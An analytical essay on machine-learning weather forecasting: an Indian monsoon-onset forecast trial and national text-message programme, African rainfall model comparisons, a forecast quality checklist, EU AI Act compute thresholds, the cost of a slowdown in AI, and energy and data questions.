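Much of Indian farming depends on a single rainy season of about four months. Farmers choose their crops, buy seed and hire labour around its start. Seedlings die if farmers sow after a first burst of rain and a long dry spell follows, but farmers who wait too long lose part of the growing season. In *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) compared harvests across Indian districts from 1997 to 2022. Rains that started about a week and a half later than usual lowered rice yields by 1 to 1.7% and cotton yields by 2.6 to 4.3%. The losses remained after they accounted for total rainfall.

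Farmers had little information about when the monsoon would reach them. India's national weather service, the India Meteorological Department (IMD), forecast the monsoon's arrival over Kerala, at the southern tip of the country, and then tracked its progress north. But the date it reaches Kerala is almost unrelated to the date it arrives elsewhere. M. Ravichandran, India's earth sciences secretary, acknowledged in Informist's *IMD to issue granular forecast of southwest monsoon advancement in 15 states* that the department had never given dates for particular districts. In the southern state of Telangana, where the trial took place, the date the rains start has a standard deviation of about 20 days. Fewer than 10% of the farmers in the trial got information about the season from the government or its farm advisers, and most relied on other farmers.

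### A trial in 250 villages

Burlig and colleagues ran the trial in 2022 and first published it as a working paper, *The value of forecasts* (2024). They randomly assigned 100 villages to a forecast, 50 to insurance against a late monsoon and 100 to neither, covering about 1,240 households. The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute, a German climate research centre, whose statistical method uses climate data from the preceding months to predict the local start of the rains more than a month ahead. The method is not a machine-learning weather model, so the trial shows what a good forecast can do, however it is made.

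Interviewers first gave each farmer ten beans to distribute over two-week periods, to show when the farmer thought the rains would come. Some farmers expected the rains four weeks earlier than others. The forecast correctly predicted an average year, with the rains starting between 11 and 19 June. Two weeks after farmers heard it, their expectations were 26% closer to the actual date than those of farmers in the other villages.

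What the farmers then did depended on what they had expected. The table compares them with farmers in control villages who had similar expectations.

| Change due to the forecast | Had expected early rains | Had expected average timing | Had expected late rains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land cultivated | −22% | −3% | +21% |
| Spending on seed, fertiliser and labour | −9% | −4% | +31% |
| Farm profit | −$401 | −$119 | −$65 |
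| Farm profit, farmers without flood losses | −$341 | −$96 | +$498 |

Of these changes, only the optimists' cut in land and the pessimists' extra spending are significant at the 5% level. The pessimists were also 17 percentage points more likely to plant a cash crop such as cotton. Their extra investment should have paid off, but floods in early July damaged the crops of more than half the farmers, and those who had invested more had more to lose. Among farmers who escaped the floods, the pessimists' harvest was 57% larger than their counterparts'. The gain in profit is too uncertain to rely on, and the economists had not planned this analysis in advance.

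The optimists, who had expected a good year, planted less after learning that it would be an ordinary one. Their farm profits fell by about 40% of the average. Some seem to have put more effort into other businesses, but the estimated extra profit was only $80, and both profit estimates are uncertain. In theory, accurate information should leave nobody worse off on average, but the optimists might have earned more that season without it.

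Among all farmers, those in the forecast villages ate food worth 7% more per person. An index that combines food and other spending, assets, livestock and savings rose by 0.06 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. This gain is small, about half the effect of a large irrigation scheme, but a forecast costs far less.

The Potsdam forecast was right in the year of the trial, so the trial measured the value of a correct forecast. Over the previous 50 years, the forecast would have been within a week of the true date in 37. The trial provides no evidence about what happens to farmers in the roughly one year in four when the forecast is wrong.

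Graham and Hoyer (2025) of Google Research described these results much more favourably in *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions*, writing that the study found "an almost doubling of their annual income". The main results don't support that claim. The largest estimated gain in farm profit, among pessimists who escaped the floods, is about 47% and isn't statistically significant.

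### Choosing models by the farmer's decision

The 2025 programme began when a team led from the University of Chicago compared six existing machine-learning models with ECMWF's physics-based IFS. The team measured how well each model predicted the date when a farmer could safely sow, whereas standard benchmarks measure errors in pressure or rainfall over the whole globe. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

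Forecasting the monsoon's onset required a definition of the onset date. Agronomists usually use the first five-day wet spell that brings a typical amount of rain for the place, provided no ten-day dry spell follows within 30 days. Forecasters can't rule out that dry spell without predicting the weather another month ahead. The team therefore replaced this condition with a simpler rule and ignored any wet spell before 2 June, the median date on which the monsoon reaches Kerala. This removed about 74% of the false starts.

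The researchers also ran the models as a weather service would, twice a week from early May, instead of starting each test a few days before a known event. This schedule penalised models that repeatedly forecast rains that did not come. The researchers checked the forecasts against Indian rain gauges rather than ERA5, and included 1965 to 1978, which came before the training data of nearly all the networks. Without those years, most models would have had only about six monsoons outside their training data for testing.

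In the main monsoon region of central India, most models predicted the date of monsoon onset about two days more accurately than the historical average did, for forecasts up to 15 days ahead. Beyond that, most were no better than the average, although a few, including the IFS, kept some skill for around three weeks. When the models' raw probabilities of onset were high, onset generally happened less often than forecast.

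The University of Chicago announced that NeuralGCM and AIFS had "consistently outperformed other AI and conventional models", but Masiwal and colleagues found that no model was best on every measure and that the sample was too small for a definite ranking. They chose NeuralGCM and AIFS partly by elimination. GraphCast's forecasts had too little skill several weeks ahead, and FuXi in some years did not predict any start to the rains. A version of FuXi built for longer forecasts could not run on live data. GenCast did well but needed about 100 times as much computing as the others.

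The test therefore doesn't show that machine learning forecasts the monsoon better than the best physics-based model. Machine learning's clearest advantage was that the team could rerun 60 years of forecasts with the exact version of the model it planned to use, which is rarely possible with a physics-based model, and could make new forecasts without a supercomputer.

### What the farmer already knows

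Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* that the usual baseline, the historical record of monsoon start dates, underestimates what farmers know because it doesn't account for their being able to see whether it has rained yet.

Suppose that in 100 past years the rains started in June in 80, in the first week of July in 10, and later in the other 10. If the rains haven't started by 1 July, only the 20 years with later starts are relevant. The rains started in the first week of July in 10 of those 20, so the chance for the coming week is 50%, compared with 10% across all 100 years. The team's statistical model updates the odds in this way, using 124 years of rain-gauge records. In one area of southern India, it raised the estimated chance of the rains starting in the week after 26 June from 9% to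 42%.

This simple model did better than the raw NeuralGCM forecasts. At longer lead times, it also did better on some measures than NeuralGCM forecasts corrected for overconfidence. Aitken and colleagues concluded that the AI models' forecasts alone were not good enough to send to farmers more than a week ahead.

They therefore combined all three sources. For each of the next four weeks, the blended model takes the updated historical odds and the wettest five days and driest ten days that AIFS and NeuralGCM predict. A regression fitted to past years turns these into a probability that the rains will start that week. The regression also multiplies the odds by the predicted rain, so the same wet spell can count for more or less depending on the date. Five days of rain forecast for late May are probably a false start, while the same forecast for late June probably marks the real start of the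 rains.

From 2000 to 2024, the blend's Brier score for forecasts one week ahead was roughly 15% better than the updated odds' score and about 25% better than the fixed historical record's. The advantage shrank with lead time but lasted all four weeks. The 15% figure is the fairer measure of what the AI models added, though it may be slightly too high because both networks had trained on many of the same years. From 1965 to 1978, which their training data didn't cover, the gains were smaller and lasted three weeks.

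### Thirty-eight million text messages

The forecasts went out as probabilities, so that each family could decide how much risk to take. Precision Development, a non-profit that advises small farmers, led the design of the messages and tested them with farmers. In focus groups, farmers said they didn't regard rain in April or May as monsoon rain, so the team stopped counting it in the forecast.

The ministry sent the messages through its own texting service. They went to 38,845,214 recipients in 13 states and five languages, according to a minister's written reply to parliament reported in IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*. The state of Odisha reached nearly a million more people with voice messages.

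The season was a hard test for the forecasts. The monsoon reached the mainland in Kerala on 24 May, eight days early, which led many people to expect early rain everywhere. Five days later it stopped advancing for more than two weeks. A farmer who had sown when the monsoon reached Kerala could have lost the crop. Forecasts started on 20 May by both AIFS and NeuralGCM had predicted heavy rain in the south followed by almost three dry weeks across central India. The blended forecasts that the ministry sent out had a Brier score about 20% better than forecasts based on the historical record, which did badly that year.

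In seven of the programme's 28 areas, each about 220 km across, the forecast came too late to be useful because the rains had already begun, by the farming definition, before the first message went out. Aitken and colleagues left these areas out of the scores, which is reasonable for judging the model but not the service.

### Sowing, yields and income

The organisers know how many messages the ministry sent and how accurate the forecasts were, but there is much less evidence about how farmers used them. Government call centres phoned farmers in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, and according to IANS between 31 and 52% had adjusted their planting, mostly by changing when they prepared the land and sowed. The rains stalled for more than two weeks that year, so many farmers would have delayed sowing even without a text message. To find out how many, researchers would have to compare farmers who received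 messages with similar farmers who did not.

Nobody has yet published figures for the programme's effect on yields or income. Michael Kremer, a Nobel-winning economist who helped to lead the work, estimates that such forecasts are "likely generating more than $100 for farmers for each dollar invested". This is a projection, but it is not absurd, because text messages are so cheap. If it costs 5 cents to reach a farmer for a season, an average gain of $5 would give a return of $100 per dollar. A gain that small is almost impossible to detect in a small study. The trial in Telangana could measure farm profits only to within a few hundred dollars at best.

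Aitken and colleagues argue that researchers should judge forecasts by how many farmers change a decision, instead of by one season's harvests. A farmer who understands an accurate forecast and acts on it should expect to benefit, but the harvest may not show this. Suppose a forecast gives an 80% chance of a flood, and no flood comes. Farmers who paid for precautions will have lower profits than their neighbours, although the precautions were sensible. A cautious farmer may also be better off choosing a hardy seed with a lower average yield.

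This is a good argument about what a single season can show, but it assumes that the forecasts are accurate and that farmers understand them. A farmer who misreads the message also changes a decision, so the 31 to 52% would measure benefit only if nearly all the farmers it counts had understood the odds correctly. The optimists in Telangana cut their planting and earned less, which suggests that the expected benefit might take a long time to appear in farmers' incomes.

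The trial's results also may not apply to the texting programme. In the trial, interviewers visited each household and worked with ICRISAT, a crop research institute that farmers in the area had known for decades. A text message from a ministry may persuade fewer people, but its recipients may be more likely to share it. One farmer in Madhya Pradesh told the University of Chicago that they had passed the forecast on to others, whereas in the trial Burlig and colleagues found no sign that untreated farmers in forecast villages had changed their expectations.

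### The 2026 season

Agri Times' *Government pilots AI based local monsoon forecasting to aid kharif sowing* reported that India planned to move to in-house systems for 2026, using physics-based models from the Indian Institute of Tropical Meteorology. In May, IMD launched a system that combines such models with AI and statistics. According to Rediff (2026), it issues probabilistic forecasts every Wednesday, up to four weeks ahead, for 3,196 blocks (subdivisions of a district) in 15 states and one union territory. Farmers receive them through the agriculture ministry.

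A block is far smaller than the areas used in 2025, so the new forecasts look much more precise, but it is hard to tell whether they are. The long-term rainfall record that the Chicago team used draws on 1,380 gauges for the whole country, fewer than half the number of blocks. Denser data exist but are less consistent. The minister who launched the system gave its margin of error as about four days. That figure means little without the lead time, because a forecast made four weeks before the rains can miss by many more days than one made three days before.

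The season was difficult again. Cropin's *Kharif 2026* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells farming software, describes a late and weak start, a rainfall deficit of nearly 38% in June and a sown area 20.8% below the previous year's in early July, followed by a recovery. An accurate local onset date is most useful when the monsoon is late. No evaluation of the 2026 block forecasts seems to have appeared yet. Aitken and colleagues planned to post their own model's 2026 forecasts in a public archive as they made them, as they had in 2025, which would let anyone check that model.

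### Rainfall forecasts in Africa

The Indian results have encouraged similar work elsewhere. SciDev.Net's *India's AI monsoon predictions 'inspire investment'* (2025) reports that the Gates Foundation is paying the Chicago team to test models over East and West Africa. A related programme works with five countries, including Ethiopia, Kenya and Nigeria, and plans to add 25 more by the end of 2027. The need for better forecasts is greater there than in most places. Masiwal and colleagues note that in some low-income countries, a forecast for tomorrow is less accurate than a forecast for next week in a rich country.

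*Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (Nath, Sow and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether machine learning can close that gap. It compares GraphCast, GenCast and FGN with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble across Africa. Nath, Sow and colleagues applied the same statistical correction to all four, similar to the one Biegert and colleagues used for record-breaking weather, but this time tested it on periods not used to fit it. The results should be close to what a forecaster in Nairobi or Dakar could get from each model after correcting its forecasts locally.

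The machine-learning models were better than the IFS by about 5% in the median location. They were consistently better in wet regions, but the IFS was better in dry highlands, where its finer grid represents the mountains that affect rainfall. In most seasons, all the models were better than forecasts based on the historical record, even at long lead times. After correction, GraphCast's single forecast was about as good as FGN's ensemble, except at longer lead times.

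A gain of 5% is useful, but it would not by itself bring African forecasts up to European standards. A larger obstacle is the shortage of observations. Machine-learning models train on ERA5, whose rainfall over Africa has known errors caused by poor coverage, and each forecast starts from a less accurate analysis where measurements are few. Nath and colleagues cite growing evidence that AI models lose at least as much skill as physics-based ones when observations become scarcer, so cheaper computing does not remove the need for weather balloons and rain gauges.

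Third, the forecasts are harder to check. Africa's rain-gauge network is sparse and shrinking, so Nath and colleagues had to use three datasets that estimate rain mostly from satellite images and adjust the estimates with the available gauges. They scored the models against each dataset separately and trusted the results that agreed. This is sensible, but all three datasets use infrared images of clouds and some gauge data, so they may share errors. Where no gauge exists, a 5% difference between two models could be smaller than the error in the rainfall estimates used to score them.

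The Indian method may work better in other countries than this suggests. When Aitken and colleagues shortened the rain-gauge record behind their statistical model, that model got worse but its blend with AI forecasts hardly did, which is encouraging for countries with only a few decades of data. However, the AI forecasts still started from analyses that included India's current observations, and a country with few gauges and balloons would lack comparable observations.

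### Competing on quality

Cheap models also make it easy to sell bad forecasts. In *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (October 2026), Aitken, Tippett and colleagues describe a market in which start-ups and app developers offer forecasts to agriculture ministries that can't tell good ones from bad. In such a market, providers have no reason to pay for quality, and poor forecasts may drive out good ones.

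Some of their examples show how a good score can mislead. Several leading AI models predict drizzle on days that stay dry. This hardly affects their average error, but a farmer who needs dry days for the harvest would see more than twice as many wet days in the forecast as occur. In another example, a company shows that its model beats the historical average by 30%, and a government pays millions for it, unaware that a free model beats the same average by 45%.

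The proposal is a common checklist for forecasts that governments send to farmers. Providers would have to explain their tests well enough for others to repeat them, and compare their forecasts with both free models and the historical record. They would test forecasts of the event that the farmer cares about, on years the model was not trained on, and on a regular schedule that exposes false alarms. They would also have to show that farmers understand the messages. In one imagined failure, farmers take a text giving a 90% chance of rain to mean heavy rain, and spend money protecting their fields from a flood.

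The most damaging mistake is a confident but wrong date for the start of the rains. Suppose that sowing now earns a farmer 100 dollars more than waiting if the rains last, but loses 300 if a dry spell kills the seedlings, and that the true chance of the rains lasting is 60%. A farmer told only that the rains have arrived sows, and loses 60 dollars on average (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 300). If told the 60% chance, the farmer waits and loses nothing. A neighbour with a well, who would lose only 50 dollars in a dry spell, can sow on the same information and gain 40 on average. The example follows the cost-loss model, but here the wrong choice can leave a family without a season's harvest. Arun Shanker, a crop scientist in Hyderabad, told SciDev.Net that a bad early call can mean dead seedlings, the cost of sowing again and lost time. Shanker would like the messages to include soil moisture and heat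 as well as rain.

After losing a crop that way, farmers may distrust even a much better forecast. In Telangana, where the forecast was right, farmers' trust in it grew over the season and ended slightly higher among those whose fields had flooded than among the rest. They seem to have understood that the forecast predicted when the rains would start, not whether there would be floods.

Several of the people behind the checklist, including Kremer, also built India's 2025 forecasts, so they would be helping to write the rules for their own product. They present the checklist as a first draft and suggest that the World Meteorological Organization or regional agencies could take it over. So far it is voluntary, and they have not settled who would certify that a provider had followed it.

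## Whether slower AI deployment would delay better forecasts

The argument that better forecasts are a reason for faster AI depends on premise 5, that slowing AI as a whole would delay the benefit. Limits on the largest AI systems would have little direct effect on weather models, which need little computing power and fall outside both the EU's rules for general-purpose AI and the main pause proposals. A broader slowdown could still affect them indirectly, because weather researchers have drawn on methods, chips and staff from the rest of the AI industry, and general-purpose AI has begun to help them build models.

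### The computing behind a weather model

Lawmakers often judge the size of an AI system by the computing that went into its training, counted in floating-point operations. One operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast for roughly four weeks on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips, and Google Cloud's *TPU v4* gives the chip's top speed as 275 trillion operations a second. Four weeks is about 2.42 million seconds, so the training took at most:

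32 × 2,420,000 × 275 trillion ≈ 2.1 × 10²² operations

The EU's AI Act sets the threshold for its strictest rules on general-purpose models at 10²⁵ operations, about 470 times the estimate for training Google's forecasting model. The real gap is probably wider, because the estimate assumes chips running at top speed, which they rarely do. The estimate leaves out trial runs, but Google could have repeated the whole training 400 times without reaching the threshold.

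The same arithmetic works for other models. *One2N* (2026) lists the training hardware of several global networks, including NeuralGCM, which supplied part of India's monsoon forecasts, and Microsoft's Aurora. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) describes HRRRCast, a new network that forecasts American weather on a 3 km grid. The table uses assumed top speeds of 312 trillion operations a second for Nvidia's A100 chip and 990 trillion for its H100.

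| Model | Chips | Training time | Operations, at most | The EU threshold is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 32 TPU v4 | 4 weeks | 2.1 × 10²² | 470 times |
| Aurora, first stage only | 32 A100 | 2.5 weeks | 1.5 × 10²² | 660 times |
| NeuralGCM | 256 TPU v4 | 3 weeks | 1.3 × 10²³ | 80 times |
| HRRRCast | 8 H100 | 1.5 months | 3.1 × 10²² | 320 times |

Google's current model, WeatherNext 3, has more layers and a finer grid than its predecessor. Rasp and colleagues report that each of its two copies trained for 6.7 days, but they don't report the number of chips. If Google had used a full pod of 4,096 TPU v4 chips for each copy, 128 times as many as for GraphCast, training both would have taken about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, an eighth of the threshold. This is a rough estimate, and the true figure could be higher because newer chips are faster.

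Some researchers now train forecasting networks with far less computing. *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* (2026) describes ASTRA, an ensemble network with the same grid spacing as GraphCast. Training it took 449 chip-hours on Nvidia H200s, about a twenty-ninth of the computing used to train GraphCast, by the paper's conversion between chips. *Sonny-ENS* (2026) describes an ensemble network trained on two graphics processors. It had a better CRPS than NeuralGCM's ensemble for temperature about 1.5 km up at one, three, five and ten days ahead. For the height of the 500 hPa surface, its CRPS was better at one day and within 1.3% at the other three lead times.

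### What the law covers

Weather models fall outside the rules partly because they are below the compute thresholds and partly because they are not general-purpose. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online text of the law as of 27 July 2026, applies the 10²⁵ threshold only to general-purpose models. A model above it is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and its developer takes on extra duties, such as testing for dangerous behaviour and reporting serious incidents. The Commission can also single out smaller models, but only general-purpose ones.

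The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose, as a rule of thumb, if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. NeuralGCM's training may have taken close to 10²³ operations, but the model can't generate any of these. The guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations only on weather patterns or physical systems, and place it outside the rules because it does a narrow set of tasks.

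That example matters because the computing threshold can change, and weather models would be in a weaker position if their exemption rested on computing alone. According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft guidelines had set the threshold at 10²², which GraphCast's ceiling exceeds. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Act also has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as safety components in electricity supply. Those rules might cover a weather network built into the controls of a power grid, but they depend on what a system does, not on how fast AI in general advances.

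Proposals for stricter laws make a similar distinction. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for outside experts to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk of any of these. It's hard to see how a weather model could fail such a test. For fields that AI speeds up, such as medicine, Amodei worries more that old rules will delay the benefits. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute also aimed their calls for a pause at the largest general-purpose systems.

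A stricter pause could still cover weather models. Someone who thinks advanced AI might kill everyone has a reason to oppose exemptions, because a company could describe a very capable general system as a narrow one. On that view, a ban that is hard to evade is worth losing some useful narrow tools for a few years. A government could also limit chip sales or data centre construction, whatever their purpose. Even then, a group that needs eight chips for six weeks would get them more easily than one that needs a hundred thousand.

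### What weather models owe to the rest of AI

GraphCast is a graph neural network, a design that researchers had already used to simulate fluids and other physical systems. Other weather networks use diffusion and the transformer, which came from other areas of AI, and DeepMind's FGN draws on papers about speech synthesis. FGN, WeatherNext 3 and HRRRCast were all trained with AdamW, a standard general-purpose algorithm for adjusting a network's weights.

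Customers who wanted to train and run much larger networks also paid for the improvement in AI chips. By the conversion factors in the ASTRA paper, one Nvidia H200 does the work of five V100s, the chips Huawei used to train Pangu-Weather. Weather services are too small a market to have paid for that improvement.

Most of the people and money also came from technology companies. All 18 GraphCast researchers worked at Google, and the most accurate hurricane model of the past two seasons comes from Google DeepMind, which also builds Gemini. *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (Google, 2026) says that WeatherNext 3 supplies forecasts to Search, Gemini, Maps and Google's cloud customers. If slower AI deployment cut Google's income, its weather team could shrink.

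This is good evidence that weather forecasting benefited from general AI research before 2022. It is weaker evidence that a slowdown now would delay better forecasts, because published methods and existing chips would remain available. Any delay would depend on how much weather models still need new ideas and larger machines from outside the field.

An experiment by Alet and colleagues helps to answer this question. FGN's CRPS was 6.5% better than GenCast's on average, but FGN was a larger network, so they trained a version of FGN with the same size and time step as GenCast. That version was still 2.7% better on average, and better on more than 90% of targets. Training it on chains of its own forecasts raised the gain to 4%. The remaining 2.5 points came from a larger network, shorter time steps and four separately trained copies. More than half of the gain therefore came from a better training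 method at the same size.

That method did not need a frontier AI company either. *AIFS-CRPS*, from the public body ECMWF, described a related way of training on the CRPS six months before FGN appeared. Companies did produce the first accurate global networks, and ECMWF began its own experiments only in 2023, after several companies had published results. Since then, public and university groups have kept up at a fraction of the cost. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) announced in August that Google had also made its hurricane model open source, so others could continue developing it if Google lost interest.

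A slowdown in AI deployment could help weather research a little by making skilled engineers and chips less expensive. It could also reduce company funding for that research, and nobody seems to have measured which effect would be larger.

The best argument for premise 5 is that general-purpose AI can speed up researchers' work. Claude Fable 5 designed and programmed the correction to AIFS's hurricane winds in a few hours, which shows that a general-purpose model can do useful work on a weather system. But the correction relied on familiar techniques, and ECMWF's researchers could probably have built something similar in weeks or months, so general-purpose AI brought this gain forward by about that long.

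One case is weak evidence about the field as a whole. Amodei writes that AI now produces most of the code at major AI companies, and this presumably holds for Google's weather teams too. If general-purpose AI comes to do most of the work of designing and testing weather models, their progress will depend on its progress, and premise 5 will become largely true. Even then, researchers would keep today's AI assistants during a pause and lose only the additional help that better ones would have given.

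### The cost of a delay

Three numbers give the price of a slowdown in lost forecasts:

cost of delay = yearly value of the gain × years of delay × share of the gain that the delay touches

Suppose AI slows down by one year, and the next 10% cut in forecast errors would save 440 lives a year in the United States, the rough figure for temperature forecasts. The table also shows a more cautious value of 120 lives, for the case where little of the gain reaches the official forecast.

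| Share of the gain that the delay touches | Cost if the gain is worth 440 lives a year | Cost if it is worth 120 lives a year |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 440 lives | 120 lives |
| A tenth | 44 lives | 12 lives |
| A hundredth | 4 lives | 1 life |
| None | 0 | 0 |

Changing the share moves the answer by a factor of a hundred, or to zero, while changing the value of the forecasts moves it by a factor of about four. For deciding how fast AI should go, the share therefore matters more than whether better forecasts save 100 lives or 500.

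The share of AI's forecasting gains that a slowdown would delay depends on the kind of slowdown. A ban on all large neural networks in 2022 would have delayed nearly all of them, which is a good reason to write exemptions into any pause. A pause today on training the largest general-purpose systems would leave AIFS and the hurricane models running and affect only some of the improvements still to come.

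A tenth is a reasonable guess for that part if weather groups keep their chips, the published methods and today's coding assistants, and lose only what new methods and better assistants would have added. On that guess, a one-year pause would lead to about 44 more American deaths because temperature forecasts would be less accurate, plus an unknown number from less accurate storm forecasts and in other countries. The share would be much larger if AI takes over most scientific research within two years, and smaller if better observations matter more than better models.

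Applying the formula to medicine also shows why weather is a poor example for people who want AI to move quickly. IFP cites an estimate by Jacob Trefethen, who makes grants for global health research, that a list of missing medical technologies, including malaria vaccines and tuberculosis vaccines for adults, would save about 3.6 million lives a year. If a one-year slowdown delayed just 1% of that benefit, 36,000 lives would be lost, about 80 times the full 440. The comparison is loose, since one figure covers the world and the other a single country, and IFP doesn't estimate how much sooner AI would deliver the vaccines. Still, the case for speed is stronger for medicine than for weather forecasts.

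### Why weather was a favourable case

Advocates of faster AI deployment can reply that other fields will see gains like those in weather forecasting. How likely that is depends on why machine learning did so well at forecasting the weather.

Weather services had collected the data for decades and given much of it away. WeatherNext 3 learned from global weather states going back to 1959 and cyclone records going back to 1979. In *Weather forecasting is getting harder. DeepMind’s AI just passed a real test* (Nolan, 2025), Tom Andersson, who worked on DeepMind's hurricane model, credits the progress in hurricane forecasting to the "technical openness" of meteorologists.

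Developers can also check every forecast against observed weather, at thousands of places and within ten days for a ten-day forecast. They can test a model on past years as often as they like. Predicting the weather doesn't change it, whereas a model that predicts share prices can become less accurate once enough traders use it.

Meteorologists had also agreed on how to measure forecast accuracy. Lam and colleagues took the variables and heights for their 1,380 targets from the WeatherBench benchmark and ECMWF's scorecard, so they had less room to choose tests that favored their model. Without common measures, each company would have published its own, and weather agencies would have needed years longer to trust the results.

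Finally, agencies already knew how to use a better forecast. ECMWF could run AIFS beside the IFS and compare the two every day, at little risk to the public.

Few other uses of AI have all of this. The table gives a rough judgement for some of them.

| Use of AI | Large open record to learn from | Quick check of the answer | Agreed score | Someone ready to act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasting | Yes | Yes, within days | Yes | Yes |
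| Forecasting electricity demand | Partly, since companies hold much of it | Yes, within hours | Yes | Yes, grid operators |
| Predicting protein structures | Yes | Slower, in laboratories | Yes | Partly, researchers |
| Writing software | Yes | Yes, by running it | Partly | Yes |
| Developing medicines | Partly | No, trials take years | Partly | Only after approval |
| Advising on policy or management | Partly | Rarely | No | Yes |

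Forecasting electricity demand is the closest match to weather forecasting, and it also uses specialised systems. Among the uses of general-purpose AI, writing software is the best match, and those systems have improved at it very quickly. Developing medicines is a poor match, though most of the hopes for AI rest on it. According to Amodei, a drug candidate typically needs seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. Good results on weather are therefore evidence that AI will forecast power demand well, but much weaker evidence about how soon it will cure a disease.

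People also cite weather forecasting because it went well, and a case chosen for that reason overstates the average benefit of AI. Suppose the gains from AI in 20 fields follow a bell curve with an average of 2% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best field will typically show a gain of about 11%, so someone who took it as typical would put the average at more than five times its true value. Researchers can avoid this error by counting all the cases, as Joshi tried to do with claims about emissions, or by choosing the fields before seeing the results.

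Weather forecasting is a best case for AI, but it still shows that machine learning can beat the established methods of a mature science with decades of investment behind it. Many meteorologists doubted this before 2022. The result makes similar gains more likely in any field with good data and quick feedback, even if it barely changes the odds for the average field.

### Energy and emissions

Whether the benefit exceeds the costs (premise 4) also differs between weather models and AI as a whole. Kocsis and Baran write that AIFS uses about a thousand times less energy than the IFS and produces forecasts ten times faster.

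Some of that saving comes from forecasting in less detail. AIFS's grid boxes are about 3.4 times as wide as those in the IFS. By the rule that halving the width takes eight times the computing, a physics-based model on the coarser grid would need roughly a fortieth as much. AIFS also has 13 vertical levels to the IFS's 137, which accounts for another factor of about ten. The network's achievement is to forecast well at a resolution where a physics-based model would forecast badly.

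For now, weather centres don't save the energy, because they run both kinds of model. If one IFS forecast uses 1,000 units of energy, adding an AIFS forecast brings the total to 1,001. The analysis that AIFS starts from also needs a physics-based model. A country does save the energy if it runs a neural network instead of building its own physics-based centre.

Training adds little electricity use. GraphCast trained on 32 TPU v4 chips for four weeks. At the average of 170 watts per chip that Google Cloud measured, the chips used about 3.7 megawatt-hours, roughly what an American electricity customer uses in four months. Cooling, other machines and trial runs would raise the figure, perhaps several times over, but it would still be tiny.

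The estimated climate effects of AI as a whole are much larger. In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) added AI to DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate, and considered two futures with weak climate policy. If AI affects growth about as much as earlier computer technology did, it adds 0.1°C to global warming by 2100. If it resembles a new industrial revolution, it adds 0.8°C. The resulting climate costs cancel about a fifth of AI's economic gains in the first future and a quarter in the second.

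| Change in yearly emissions in 2100, billions of tonnes of CO₂ | Like earlier computing | Like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and other computing | +9.9 | +40.4 |
| Larger economy | +12.8 | +21.2 |
| Uses of AI that cut emissions | −8.3 | −12.3 |
| Total | +14.4 | +49.3 |

The last reduction follows from the other figures. In the first future, more than half of the added emissions come from a richer economy rather than computers. Policy also makes a large difference. With the model's optimal carbon tax, climate costs offset less than 4% of the economic gains in either future. The projections run to the end of the century and depend heavily on assumed growth rates, so they are more like scenarios than forecasts.

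Better weather warnings count on the other side of this comparison. Ye and colleagues cite GraphCast as an example of how AI helps people adapt to a changing climate, and adaptation cuts the climate loss in the first future from 2.73% of consumption to 1.59%. But their model ties adaptation to the total stock of AI capital, so in the model each new data centre makes people a little safer from the weather. For forecasts, this assumes premise 5. GraphCast needed 32 chips, and building a thousand times more data centres for chatbots would not produce a better GraphCast. If adaptation depends mainly on specialised models and warnings, slower growth in AI capital would reduce it by less than the model implies.

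### Who pays for the observations

Private weather models also depend on inputs that companies don't pay for in full. The data behind WeatherNext 3 come mostly from public bodies:

- ECMWF supplied the reanalysis and the current analyses, and its member states and the EU fund that work.
- NASA supplied one of the two satellite rainfall records, and the radar satellite behind the other is a joint mission of NASA and Japan's space agency.
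- NOAA distributes the readings from about 5,000 airport weather stations and some 15,000 stations in regional networks, and it keeps the archive of past cyclones.
- Ships and buoys, many of them in public programmes, sent about 3,000 reports an hour in 2024.

Google paid for the chips and the researchers. When ECMWF upgraded the IFS in May 2026, Google retrained its model partly on data from ECMWF's trial runs of the new version, so that the model's forecasts would suit the new analysis. Alet and colleagues thanked ECMWF and NOAA for "invaluable datasets".

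Public research gets some value back from companies' work. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released two datasets that it had built for its own models (*PARDIG & SatWeave*, 2026). PARDIG is a global record of rainfall, and SatWeave combines images from weather satellites. Rasp and colleagues found that PARDIG agreed better with ground radar and rain gauges than NASA's rainfall record did. That could help in Africa, where researchers struggle to check rain forecasts at all. Both datasets were built with data from publicly funded satellites.

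The formula for losses from delay also applies to public budget decisions. If a government lets a weather satellite fail and takes two years to replace it, forecasts get worse from every model that starts from the analysis (the estimate of the atmosphere's current state), whether a company or a weather service built the model. The share of the benefit at risk is therefore much larger than under a pause on language models. This is consistent with the meteorologist George Craig's estimate that most of the possible gain in lead time would come from better starting conditions.
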